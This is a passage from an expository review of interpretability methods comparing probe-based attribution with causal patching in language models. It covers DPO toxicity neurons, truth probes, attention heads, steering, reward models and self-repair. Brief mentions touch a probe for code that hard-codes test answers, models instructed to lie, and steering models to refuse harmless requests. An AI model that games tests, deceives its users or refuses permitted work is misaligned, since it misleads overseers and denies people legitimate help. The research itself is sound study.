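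DPO reduced the contributions of 52 to 58 percent of the neurons and increased those of the rest. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons with reduced contributions into four groups, according to whether a neuron's vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation before DPO was positive or negative. A neuron whose vector points away from toxicity but whose activation is negative pushes the text towards toxicity, so raising its activation makes the text less toxic. They patched the groups cumulatively. The table gives the share of DPO's reduction in toxicity that each patch reproduced, calculated from Yang and colleagues' toxicity scores.

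| Neurons patched | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 best aligned with the probe | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Reduced contribution: towards toxicity, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Adding: away from toxicity, negative activation | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Adding: towards toxicity, negative activation | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| Adding: away from toxicity, positive activation (all with reduced contributions) | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

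Patching every neuron whose contribution had fallen reproduced 85 to 121 percent of DPO's effect. (The study gives two different toxicity scores for Mistral after DPO, and the other would raise Mistral's figure from 117 to 129 percent.) The readout scores therefore identified enough neurons to account for the change in the text.

But that set includes more than half of all MLP neurons, so it needs a control. Yang and colleagues don't report patching random sets of the same size, but they did patch the neurons whose contributions had risen. This made the text more toxic in all four models. In Gemma, the toxicity score rose from 0.488 to 0.686, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. In GPT-2, the patch made those predictions much worse, so that result is harder to interpret. The results for Gemma and Mistral are good evidence that the sign of the readout change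 predicts the direction of the output change for large groups of neurons.

In Llama, a group's share of the fall in the readout did not predict how much the output changed. The four groups contributed about equally to that fall, but as Yang and colleagues added each group to the patch, it reproduced a further 3, 9, 29 and 44 points of DPO's effect. Either the text depends much more on some groups than on others, or toxicity falls slowly until a patch is large enough and quickly after that. The steady increase fits the second explanation, but Yang and colleagues report only one order of patching, so the data can't distinguish between the two.

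The effects aren't additive, either. In Gemma, patching the neurons with reduced contributions lowered the toxicity score by 0.228, and patching the others raised it by 0.198. If these effects summed, patching all the neurons would lower the score by only 0.030, but DPO lowered it by 0.243. The neurons must interact, or DPO must also work through parts of the model that the patches left out, such as attention.

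Yang and colleagues chose the 256 best-aligned neurons by the angle between vᵢ and w, so the poor result for those neurons doesn't count against the readout scores. The angle doesn't reflect how much DPO changed a neuron's activation, and the two were essentially uncorrelated across all neurons. The chosen neurons were still unusually influential for their number. In Llama, they made up about one in 1,800 MLP neurons, and on average each accounted for roughly 34 times as much of DPO's effect as a typical neuron in the full set of neurons with reduced contributions.

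The share of the effect credited to toxic neurons has also varied between versions of the research. An earlier version, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, reported 4.9 percent, based on projections onto the probe. Another, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, reported 31.8 percent, based on ablating the neurons. The versions may have used different sets of neurons, so the gap can't be attributed to the choice of measure alone, but these percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

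Yang and colleagues then tested whether the probe could guide an intervention without any information from DPO. They took the 55 percent of neurons most aligned with the probe, positively or negatively, and changed each activation by 1 percent in the direction that would lower the readout. The text became about as non-toxic as after DPO, or less toxic, in all four models. Choosing the neurons with the smallest activations instead also reduced toxicity substantially, more than the first method in GPT-2 and less in the other three models. The edit's success therefore seems to depend more on changing many neurons in the right direction than on finding particular ones.

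The two measures probably agreed partly because the probes were at the last layer, where little computation remains before the model chooses the next word. The words that most closely matched Yang and colleagues' probes were mainly swear words, so lowering the readout is close to lowering those words' logits directly. Teplica and colleagues also used the last layer, so neither study shows that the measures would agree for a probe in the middle of a network.

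## Studies where the two measures pick out different components

Unlike the probes in SCIURus and the work on toxic text, Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe sits well before the last layer, at layer 20 of the 42 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing one set of features at that layer changed many of the model's answers but barely changed the probe's score. The study is an unreviewed preprint from September 2026 and covers one model and one layer, but the researchers measured both effects for every set of features they removed.

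### A truth probe in the middle of Gemma

The model read factual statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and similar subjects, and was instructed to answer incorrectly when asked whether each was true. The probe direction came from a method by Bürger and colleagues (2024), which fits the activations to two labels at once (whether the statement is true and whether it contains a negation) and keeps the part associated with truth. Even under the instruction to lie, the probe's readout separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98).

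Tiwari and colleagues ranked sparse-autoencoder features in two ways, by alignment with the probe and by the gradient of M, the gap between the "True" and "False" logits. The two rankings were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.10. They shared 2 of their top 16 features and 12 of their top 100, more than the 0.02 and 0.6 expected by chance.

This mismatch doesn't show that the two effects differ, because neither ranking measures an effect or accounts for how active a feature is. To compare the effects, the researchers removed sets of 16 features.

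Two of the sets were the top 16 of each list. A third, the shared set, contained features that ranked high on both. The top 100 of the two lists share only 12 features, so the researchers had to go past the hundredth place on both to collect 16. For the fourth set, the activation-aware mask, they gave every feature a weight between 0 and 1. They trained the weights to reproduce the probe's readout from the features' actual contributions, fᵢ(w · dᵢ), with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. They kept the 16 features with the largest weights, only 3 of which were among the 16 best aligned.

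| Set of 16 features | Answers flipped | Relative shift in readout |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware mask | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared by both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Top gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Projecting out the whole probe direction flipped 18.1 percent of answers, so the model does use this direction.

The mask was derived from the probe, without using the model's answers, yet it had the largest effect on both the probe's reading and the answers. It flipped almost as many answers as deleting the entire direction. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the failure came from using alignment without activation. But their title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, suggests that the features behind the probe's reading are not the ones behind the answer, so a reader who stops there could wrongly conclude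 that readout attribution itself had failed.

The shared set is better evidence that the two measures can disagree. It moved the readout less than a third as far as the best-aligned set did, but flipped twice as many answers. It also removed less of the activation (5.7 percent of its length, compared with 13.9 percent), so the amount removed doesn't explain why it flipped more answers.

### Which route the shared features take

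Tiwari and colleagues point out that the shared set of 16 features recovers two-thirds of the effect of deleting the probe direction. They conclude that the direction's effect on the answer is concentrated in these features, but the readout shifts make that doubtful.

Deleting the direction w sets the readout to zero, a relative shift of 1, and flips 18.1 percent of answers. If flips rose in proportion to the shift, the shared set's shift of 0.049 would flip about 0.9 percent. The mask flipped more answers per unit of shift, but even at its rate the shared set would flip only about 2 percent, and it flipped 12.1 percent. These estimates are rough because answers with margins near zero change first, so flips needn't rise in proportion to the shift. Still, most of the shared set's effect probably reaches the answer through directions other than w. Measuring the set's effect through w separately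 would settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

The alignment ranking ignores sign, so some of the shared features may raise the readout and others lower it. This cancellation could explain why the net shift is so small. But it wouldn't show that the probe direction is the main route, because on any one input the effect through the direction depends only on the net change along w.

Features can also have effects of opposite sign on the answers. As the researchers removed more shared features, the proportion of flipped answers rose to 31 percent at 96 features, then fell to 10 percent at 126, because the last 30 pushed the answer the other way. The gradient ranking doesn't account for sign either, which may be one reason why removing its top 16 features together flipped so few answers.

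The direction of the flips may indicate what the shared features contain. In a run on 800 statements, removing the set changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Part of this imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. Removing the set flipped 12 percent of the "True" answers and 4 percent of the "False" ones.

Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 percent, so 74 of the 90 flips turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. At least 70 of the 86 flips to "False" must therefore have been on true statements, although true statements made up at most 45 percent of the original "True" answers. This would be expected if the features carried evidence that a statement was true in a form that the probe mostly misses. Alternatively, the model may have been close to answering "False" on those statements anyway, because answering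 "True" to a true statement breaks the instruction to lie.

The gap between the shared and aligned features depends on the sample. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half the statements and removed them on the other half, removing the shared set flipped 12.2 percent of answers. Removing the same number of well-aligned features that were not high on the gradient list flipped 8.5 percent. On statements balanced across the twelve categories, removing the shared set flipped 8.1 percent. The sets ranked in the same order in all five resamplings, so the difference is probably real, but it may be only a few percentage points.

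The same workflow failed in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with a probe that distinguishes correct code from code that hard-codes answers to the visible tests. The sparse autoencoder reproduced only 26 percent of the probe's margin, and the other 74 percent came from the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to capture. Removing the 50 features that contributed most changed 32.7 percent of the probe's classifications on the autoencoder's reconstruction, but only 2.1 percent on the original activations. Feature attributions can't explain the share of a probe's margin that the autoencoder leaves out, so this share is worth measuring before ranking features.

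### How regularisation changes the list

Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, and the researcher chooses its strength. Tiwari and colleagues fitted a logistic truth probe with no penalty and with penalties of three increasing strengths. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent, but the features with the largest weights changed almost completely.

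The Jaccard index between the top 30 features of each penalised probe and those of the unpenalised one was 0.62 at the weakest penalty, 0.43 at the next and 0.07 at the strongest. The index divides the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in either, so these values mean the lists shared 23, 18 and 4 of their 30 features.

The least-squares formula helps to explain this. Adding a penalty of strength λ changes w ∝ Σ⁻¹c to

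w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹c

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, λI swamps Σ and w points along c, which is the direction of the difference between the class averages. The penalty therefore turns the probe gradually from the direction that best separates the examples towards the difference of averages. Logistic regression follows a different formula, but a penalty can turn its direction too.

The earlier example with two noisy coordinates, in which the output depends only on the second and noisier one, shows how far this can go. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the results are:

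| Penalty λ | First weight relative to second | Probe accuracy | Output's sensitivity to w (g · w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.95% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 99.3% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 97.6% | 0.68 |

Without a penalty, a component that writes to the first coordinate gets ten times as much credit as one that writes the same amount to the second, but with the strongest penalty they get nearly equal credit. Accuracy barely changes, so it is little help in deciding which list of components to believe.

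In this example, a stronger penalty makes the readout attribution a better guide to the output, but it would make the attribution a worse guide if the output depended on the first coordinate instead. A researcher therefore can't determine the right strength from the probe and has to test the resulting components on the model.

Tiwari and colleagues left the logistic probe out of their main experiments for this reason. The method of Bürger and colleagues doesn't require choosing a strength, so it gives a single list. That makes the result reproducible, but the features on that list aren't necessarily more important to the model's answers than those on the other lists.

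### Concept heads and function heads

A similar split appears among attention heads, although the main studies measure it without a probe. A language model can often work out a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it may answer "dirty". Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, searched for the heads involved, using seven relations that included antonyms, synonyms and past tenses, each presented in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

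Their first method was activation patching. They scrambled the examples so that the pairs no longer showed the relation, as in "house → cold, eagle → small". They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Todd and colleagues (2024) had introduced this way of choosing heads and named the sum of the chosen heads' outputs a function vector. The chosen heads can be called function heads.

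With the second method, the researchers looked for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. For each head, they calculated how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were more similar for prompts that shared a relation than for prompts that didn't, whatever their formats. These heads can be called concept heads, and the sum of their outputs is a concept vector.

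The similarity score is an imperfect substitute for a probe here. It measures how much the relation organises a head's output, without using a trained classifier, a direction w or an intervention, so it isn't a readout effect. A head whose output depends mainly on the format would score poorly even if a probe could read the relation from it perfectly. In fact, Opiełka and colleagues report that function heads do encode the relation reliably within any one format.

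The top heads in the two rankings were almost entirely different. The last column below gives the expected overlap between two random sets of 100 heads, calculated from the number of heads in each model.

| Model | Shared heads in top 20 | Shared heads in top 100 | Chance overlap in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
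| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

The two top 20 lists are largely distinct, which fits Opiełka and colleagues' description of the two sets, but the top 100 lists share about three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance. A head that encodes the relation consistently across formats is therefore more likely than most to affect the answer.

The researchers also patched activations from one format into another, in case their choice of formats had hidden the concept heads. The same function heads ranked highest. But this kind of patching tests whether one head can restore a relation that the prompt no longer shows. A head could fail this test and still be needed on ordinary prompts, for example if it works only together with other heads.

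Concept heads can also change the output when a researcher amplifies them. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of antonyms with translations into French, then gave the word "salty". Adding the function vector from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points, and adding the concept vector raised it by 49. When the vectors came from multiple-choice prompts, the function vector mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points, while the concept vector still raised the probability of "sweet" by 35.

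This is a single example, and it doesn't show that concept heads have much effect at their normal strength. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), a forerunner of the study, found that concept vectors worked best at ten times their natural size, while function vectors needed no scaling. It also found that concept vectors could encode the correct relation on prompts where the model gave the wrong answer. A model may register that the task is to give an antonym and still not produce the right antonym for a particular word.

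### What happens when both kinds are removed

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, mainly compared attention heads with recordings of human brain activity, but they also ranked the heads by patching effect and by similarity score. The model's task was to continue an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA, whose next symbol is B. In 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, they set heads to zero in the order of each ranking and compared the accuracy with that after removing equal numbers of random heads.

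| Ranking | Largest extra loss compared with random removal | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching effect (function heads) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Similarity by pattern (concept heads) | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Function heads mattered most. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, removing the top 125 function heads lowered accuracy from 71.5 percent to below the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. The researchers had chosen these heads using open-ended questions and tested them on multiple choice, so the result isn't limited to the question format used to find them.

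But removing concept heads also did more harm than random removal in all 17 models, averaged over the first 30 percent of heads removed. A high similarity score therefore gives some indication of which heads the answer depends on. The harm may come partly from function heads that also rank high for similarity. If the two lists overlap here as they did for verbal relations, removing the top fifth of concept heads also removes more function heads than random removal would. Removing only the concept heads that rank low for patching would show whether this overlap contributes to the harm.

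Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that the random sets matched the number of heads removed but not their layers. A further experiment in Llama-3.1-70B shows how much the choice of layers can matter. It tested "novelty" heads, which attend to the symbol that appears only once in a pattern. Removing the 800 heads that best fit this description left accuracy at 63.5 percent, well above the accuracy after random removal. But removing only 130 novelty heads, chosen from layers similar to those of another group of heads, lowered accuracy by 15 points.

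The other group, the "repetition" heads, attends to symbols that appear more than once. In the study's one test with an actual probe, Pinier and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the outputs of 73 concept heads in later layers to identify which of eight patterns the model was reading. When they removed 130 repetition heads, the model's accuracy fell from 70.5 to 65.0 percent, but the classifier was still right every time.

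This is weak evidence both for an output effect and for the absence of a readout effect. The loss of accuracy is small, and removing random sets of 25 heads lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points, with one set lowering it by 8.5. Later heads may also have compensated for the missing ones.

The probe result has a ceiling problem because the classifier was perfect after every removal, including the one that lowered the model's performance by 15 points. Its numerical outputs could have changed a lot without changing any classification, and the paper reports only the classifications. The similarity measure, which compares how the later concept heads arranged the items in the two answer formats, is more informative. Removing the repetition heads raised the similarity slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427, while removing the 130 novelty heads lowered it by 0.060. That supports the view that the repetition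 heads affected the answer without degrading the pattern information in the concept heads.

### Choosing heads for steering

When the goal is to change a model's behaviour, the practical test of a ranking is whether editing its top heads produces the intended change. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) compared heads chosen with probes to heads chosen for their effect on the output. The three tasks were to make a model refuse harmless requests, be less inclined to agree with the user, and write verse instead of prose.

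Their method, generative causal mediation, starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one word but lead to different responses, such as instructions to plant a flower and instructions to plant a bomb. They run the first prompt with one head's output copied from the second. The head's score is

log probability of the second response − log probability of the first response

with the copied output in place. The score covers the entire response, so it can pick up a behaviour such as writing in verse that no single word reveals.

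For the comparison, they trained a separate probe on each head to tell the two kinds of response apart and ranked the heads by probe accuracy. This accuracy measures how well the behaviour can be decoded from each head, not how much the head affects the readout of one shared probe. They produced a third ranking by knockout, using the same formula as the patching score but setting the head's output to zero instead of copying it.

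They then edited the top heads in each ranking, and another language model judged whether the response showed the intended behaviour while staying fluent and relevant. The table shows the success rates, averaged over three models and the three tasks.

| Way of steering | Patching | Knockouts | Probe accuracy | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the difference between average activations | 51% | 41% | 37% | 32% |
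| Overwrite with the average for the target behaviour | 39% | 16% | 37% | 27% |
| Apply a trained edit | 31% | 21% | 29% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 26% | 34% | 27% |

Choosing heads by patching worked better overall than choosing them by probes, but the advantage came mainly from one steering method. When the researchers steered by adding the difference between average activations, heads chosen by patching did better by 14 points. With the other two methods, the gap was less than 3 points. Across all 27 combinations of model, task and steering method, patching did better in 18, probes did better in 6, and 3 were tied. For verse in Qwen1.5-14B, overwriting the heads chosen by probes succeeded 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the heads chosen by patching.

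Knockouts also measure the effect on the output, but they did worse than probes overall and about as badly as random choice. Copying in an activation from the other prompt resembles steering, because both push the model towards the target behaviour. Knocking out a head tests whether the model needs that head to distinguish the two responses, which may not be a good guide to what the head can do when steered. The choice of intervention therefore mattered more here than whether the effect was measured on a probe or on the output.

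Sankaranarayanan and colleagues chose the heads and compared the rankings on the same 50 pairs of prompts, which may favour patching. The probes were also at a disadvantage because they had only 100 examples, split four to one between training and validation. Each probe's accuracy therefore rests on about 20 examples and can take only about 21 values, so many heads must have tied. More data might have improved the probe ranking.

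The averages also understate how much the choice of heads can matter. They include settings that steer every head, where all rankings give the same result, and a task, making the model less agreeable, on which almost any choice works. In Qwen, steering a random 3 percent of heads could succeed at this task every time. On the two harder tasks, the first way of steering succeeded 39 percent of the time with heads chosen by patching, 23 percent with heads chosen by probes and 18 percent with heads chosen at random. A head's probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether editing the head would work on those tasks.

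### Choosing by alignment, checking by output

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, pick attention heads by their alignment with a concept vector, then test how those heads affect the model's output. They call this method SAMD (scalable attention module discovery). For reasoning, the concept vector was the model's average activation over 100 grade-school mathematics questions from the GSM8K benchmark. They scored each head by the cosine similarity between its output and this vector, averaged over the questions, and took the top five heads.

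Multiplying the outputs of these five heads by 1.4 raised the GSM8K score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 84.61 to 85.44 percent. In Gemma-7B, a factor of 1.2 raised it from 54.36 to 56.71 percent. The benchmark has 1,319 test questions, so the gains are about 11 and 31 more correct answers. The first gain, 0.83 points, is less than the standard error of a single score, about one point. Su and colleagues also chose the factors by trying several values, and they built the concept vector from 100 test-set questions, although they didn't use the answers.

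Cosine similarity ignores the size of a head's output. If the concept direction is (1, 0), a head that writes (0.1, 0) has a cosine of 1 but adds only 0.1 to the readout, while a head that writes (3, 3) has a cosine of 0.71 and adds 3. SAMD would rank the first head higher. Tiwari and colleagues' alignment ranking has much the same fault.

It is also not entirely clear what the five heads align with, because Su and colleagues averaged activations over mathematics questions without subtracting an average for other text. The concept vector may reflect whatever the model computes at the end of any question, as well as anything specific to reasoning. The study compared the amplified model with the unaltered one, so its results don't show whether amplifying five other heads would have helped as much. Ranking the same heads by their effect on the output would show whether alignment had found the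 ones that matter most for solving the problems.

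## Direct effects, indirect effects and compensation

A component can rank high by attribution and low by its effect on the output even if the output depends only on the probe direction. The clearest case is a reward model, a language model retrained to score responses by how much people would prefer them. The score is the dot product of the final activation with a fixed weight vector, which serves as the probe direction, plus a constant. The probe's readout and the model's output therefore differ only by that constant, so any disagreement between the two rankings must come from how the researcher measures the effects.

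Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, ranked the components of two reward models in two ways and got very different lists. One of the models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, each with an attention layer and an MLP. For the attribution, Nadaf took the dot product of the score's weight vector with what each component writes at the final token. For the patching test, Nadaf ran the model on the better of two responses, replaced one component's output with its output on the worse response, and recorded the change in the score. On a pair of responses from the helpfulness category, the top three were:

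| Rank | By attribution | By patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP 31 (5.60) | MLP 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP 30 (1.90) | MLP 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP 29 (0.91) | Attention 0 (6.09) |

Across all 64 components, the rank correlation between the two lists was −0.445, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. It was −0.255 for correctness and −0.067 for safety. In the second model, ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B, the three correlations were −0.282, 0.125 and 0.075. The averages, −0.256 for the first model and −0.027 for the second, deserve little weight because Nadaf used only one pair of responses for each category. Patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, and attribution took about 10 seconds.

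The attribution measures a component's direct effect, which is what the component itself adds to the score. Patching measures the total effect, which also includes the changes that replacing the component causes in later ones. The difference between the two is the indirect effect. MLP 0 adds little to the score directly, but every later layer takes its output as input, so replacing it disturbs almost everything downstream. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) notes that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task. MLP 0's high rank in the reward model is therefore weak evidence that it is involved in helpfulness specifically.

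The patching effect is also suspiciously large. Replacing every activation would turn the run on the better response into the run on the worse one, so the score would change by exactly the difference between the two runs' scores. That difference averaged 6.4 over 200 helpfulness pairs, but replacing MLP 0 alone changed the score by 30.31. Unless this pair had an unusually large difference, the patch probably created a mixture of activations that the model never produces on real text. The patch also covered every token, whereas the attribution included only the components' outputs at the last token.

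Nadaf attributes the small patching effects of the late MLPs to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for the loss. Redundancy can't explain the small effect of MLP 31, because only the final normalisation comes after it. A simpler possibility is that MLP 31 adds about the same amount to the scores of the better and worse responses. Swapping its outputs between the two responses would then change very little, although each output makes a large contribution.

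### How later components make up a loss

Redundancy can still hide the effect of an earlier component. Suppose a probe at layer 20 gives a readout of 4, with head A contributing 3 and head B contributing 1. Each unit along w adds one logit to M, the model's preference for the right answer, so M is also 4. A backup head in layer 25 normally writes nothing, but if the readout falls below 2, the backup head writes along w and replaces 70 percent of what is missing.

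Removing head A then has the following consequences:

1. The readout at layer 20 falls from 4 to 1.
2. If nothing else changed, M would also fall from 4 to 1.
3. The backup head receives the low reading and adds 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.
4. M ends at 3.1, and the model still gives the right answer.

The readout has fallen by 75 percent but the output by only 23 percent. To confirm that the model does use the direction, a researcher can freeze the backup head at its normal output of zero and remove A again. M then falls by the full 3.

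Removing head B lowers the readout only to 3, too small a drop to activate the backup head. M therefore falls by 1, more than the 0.9 it loses when head A is removed. A has three times B's effect on the readout but a smaller effect on the output.

The order changes here because the backup head compensates for only one of the two losses. If it replaced 70 percent of every loss, the net loss would be 0.9 from removing A and 0.3 from removing B, and the ranking would stay the same. Uniform compensation also couldn't explain the main result of the truth-probe study, in which the features with smaller effects on the readout flipped more answers.

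### How much of a loss the model makes up

Researchers first noticed compensation in GPT-2 small, on the kind of sentence about Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues also used. When they ablated the heads that normally copy the name "Mary" to the output, other heads began to copy it instead. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers while models recalled facts, and found that another layer would compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to teach a network to cope with losses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites that study's estimate that the compensation restored about 70 percent of the lost effect.

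Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the data used to train Pythia-1B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 logits directly and replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 logits. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied so much between tokens that Rushing and Nanda reject describing it as a fixed percentage of the direct effect. On some tokens, self-repair was larger than the lost direct effect, so replacing the head raised the logit.

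They also found that some of the repair comes from normalisation and requires no other component to respond. Removing a head usually shortens the final activation, so dividing by its length leaves everything else larger. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, and ΔD is the change in the head's direct effect, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔD

Suppose the original logit is 15, ΔD is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 percent change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide. This offset is much smaller if M is a difference between two logits, since 2 percent of a difference of 3 is 0.06.

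The kind of ablation also affects the normalisation divisor. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, zeroing its output reduced the divisor every time, while replacing it with the head's output on other text reduced it 91 percent of the time. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation.

Another source of self-repair is the loss of a correction. Suppose a head adds 1 logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no backup has taken over. The head's net contribution was 0.3 all along, and its direct effect overstated it. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this correction to small sets of neurons, which differed between prompts. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP often offset at least 10 percent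 of a head's direct effect.

Newer measurements suggest that such corrections are normal in many models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the two vectors partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the vectors are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first wrote. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

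The correction varies by direction. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how the second layer responds to small changes along the directions in which the first layer wrote most strongly. The responses clustered around −1, where the second layer removes the change completely, and 0.5, where it adds another half to the change. A probe placed between the two layers could therefore read a signal that the second layer then removes. Patrawala and colleagues didn't test any probes, but a researcher can check for this by measuring the readout effect again one or two layers later.

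Patrawala and colleagues also scaled the first layer's contribution to the second layer's input. Doubling it strengthened the correction. When they removed it, the second layer replaced part of it by writing in the same direction, particularly early in the network. They caution that removal creates states that don't occur in normal use, and that the replacement may be unrelated to the usual correction. GPT-2 showed no systematic opposition between adjacent layers, yet Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in that model, so compensation must have other causes as well.

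### Direct effects in the study of sign errors

A direct effect can be much larger or much smaller than the total effect. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) report examples of both in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They studied five models that sometimes wrote a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, while calculating determinants and integrals. Their output measure, which they call the lead, was the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. They calculated the direct effect of individual attention heads on the lead, then ablated the heads and measured how much the lead changed.

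In Microsoft's Phi-4, one head in layer 36 contributed 2.89 logits directly to the lead on determinant errors, more than any MLP layer in the model. Zeroing the head lowered the lead by only 0.46 logits, and in a repeat of the experiment the lead rose by 0.01. At least 84 percent of the direct effect therefore did not appear in the output. Normalisation probably explains only a small part of this gap, because the median lead was 17.8 logits and a 2 percent change in the divisor would restore only about 0.36.

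Google's Gemma-3-27B showed the reverse. On integrals, the direct effects of its late heads were essentially zero, and the top-ranked head's was −0.01 logits. Yet zeroing one of these heads lowered the lead by 1.01 logits on the first set of errors and by 0.45 on a second set held back for confirmation. Zeroing another raised it by 1.36 and 0.51. Zeroing all the heads that Agarwal and colleagues had classed as pushing towards the written sign lowered the lead by 1.64 and 0.80, while zeroing control heads changed it by at most 0.02.

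Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the heads work through later MLP layers. A head can write a vector at right angles to the direction that separates plus from minus, and an MLP that takes this vector as input can then write along that direction. An attribution that counts only direct contributions assigns the whole effect to the MLP. The head would have no readout effect on a probe between it and the MLP, but could have a large one on a probe after the MLP.

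The explanation is plausible, but they didn't isolate the route. Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe, could do this. It changes what one chosen later component receives from the head and leaves the input to all the others unchanged. If the effect on the lead remains when only the MLPs receive the changed output, then the head does affect the lead through the MLPs.

Agarwal and colleagues also see compensation among the MLP layers, but the evidence is weaker. They removed the part of an MLP layer's output that lies along the sign direction, either for one layer at a time or for five together. On determinants in Qwen-2.5-72B, removing it from the most important layer lowered the lead by 0.46, and removing it from all five lowered the lead by 2.52. They interpret this to mean that several layers write the same signal and the others compensate when one is missing.

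Five layers that never compensate for each other could produce nearly the same result. The second most important layer had an effect of 0.42, so the five separate effects could add up to as much as 2.14. The remaining 0.38 is less than the average drop of 0.42 when random sets of five layers get the same treatment. In Llama-3.3-70B, the two most important layers lowered the lead on integrals by 3.46 and 2.62, which accounts for most of the joint effect of 7.09. Small individual effects and a large joint effect show that the work is spread across layers. Showing compensation requires comparing the direct and total effects of the same component on the same inputs, as in the Phi result.

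### Logits and flipped answers

Counting flipped answers can miss large effects. In Phi, a stronger intervention on several components together lowered the lead on determinant errors by 6.70 logits, about a third, but changed no signs because the lead had averaged 19.5. An average can also hide effects. In Mistral-Small-24B, removing the sign direction from the chosen MLP layers lowered the average lead on determinant errors by only 0.32, but it changed 11 of 142 signs, compared with about 4 for random sets of layers. The leads that changed sign were small to begin with. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for finding components, since many components usually contribute and few can change an answer alone. They trust the logit difference most.

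Probability can't fall below zero, so it can hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda patched heads in GPT-2 small on the task with the two names, where earlier research had identified two heads that lower the score of the right name. In the corrupted run, the right name's probability was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, short of the 0.027 needed to count as detected. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they used the logit difference instead. But a patch that damages the model in general can raise the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

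### A fair comparison

The probe and the output should face the same intervention, on the same inputs and at the same tokens. The two effects must also be of the same kind. In the example with the backup head, removing head A causes these drops:

| Quantity | Later components frozen | Later components free |
|---|---|---|
| Readout at layer 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Readout along w at the final layer | 3 | 0.9 |
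| Output M | 3 | 0.9 |

The final readout and the output agree in both columns. They seem to disagree only if the researcher compares a direct effect of 3 with a total effect of 0.9, the kind of comparison *reward-lens* makes. The readout at layer 20 is 3 in both columns because the backup head comes after the probe. Measuring the readout again at later layers would therefore show where the model compensates for the loss.

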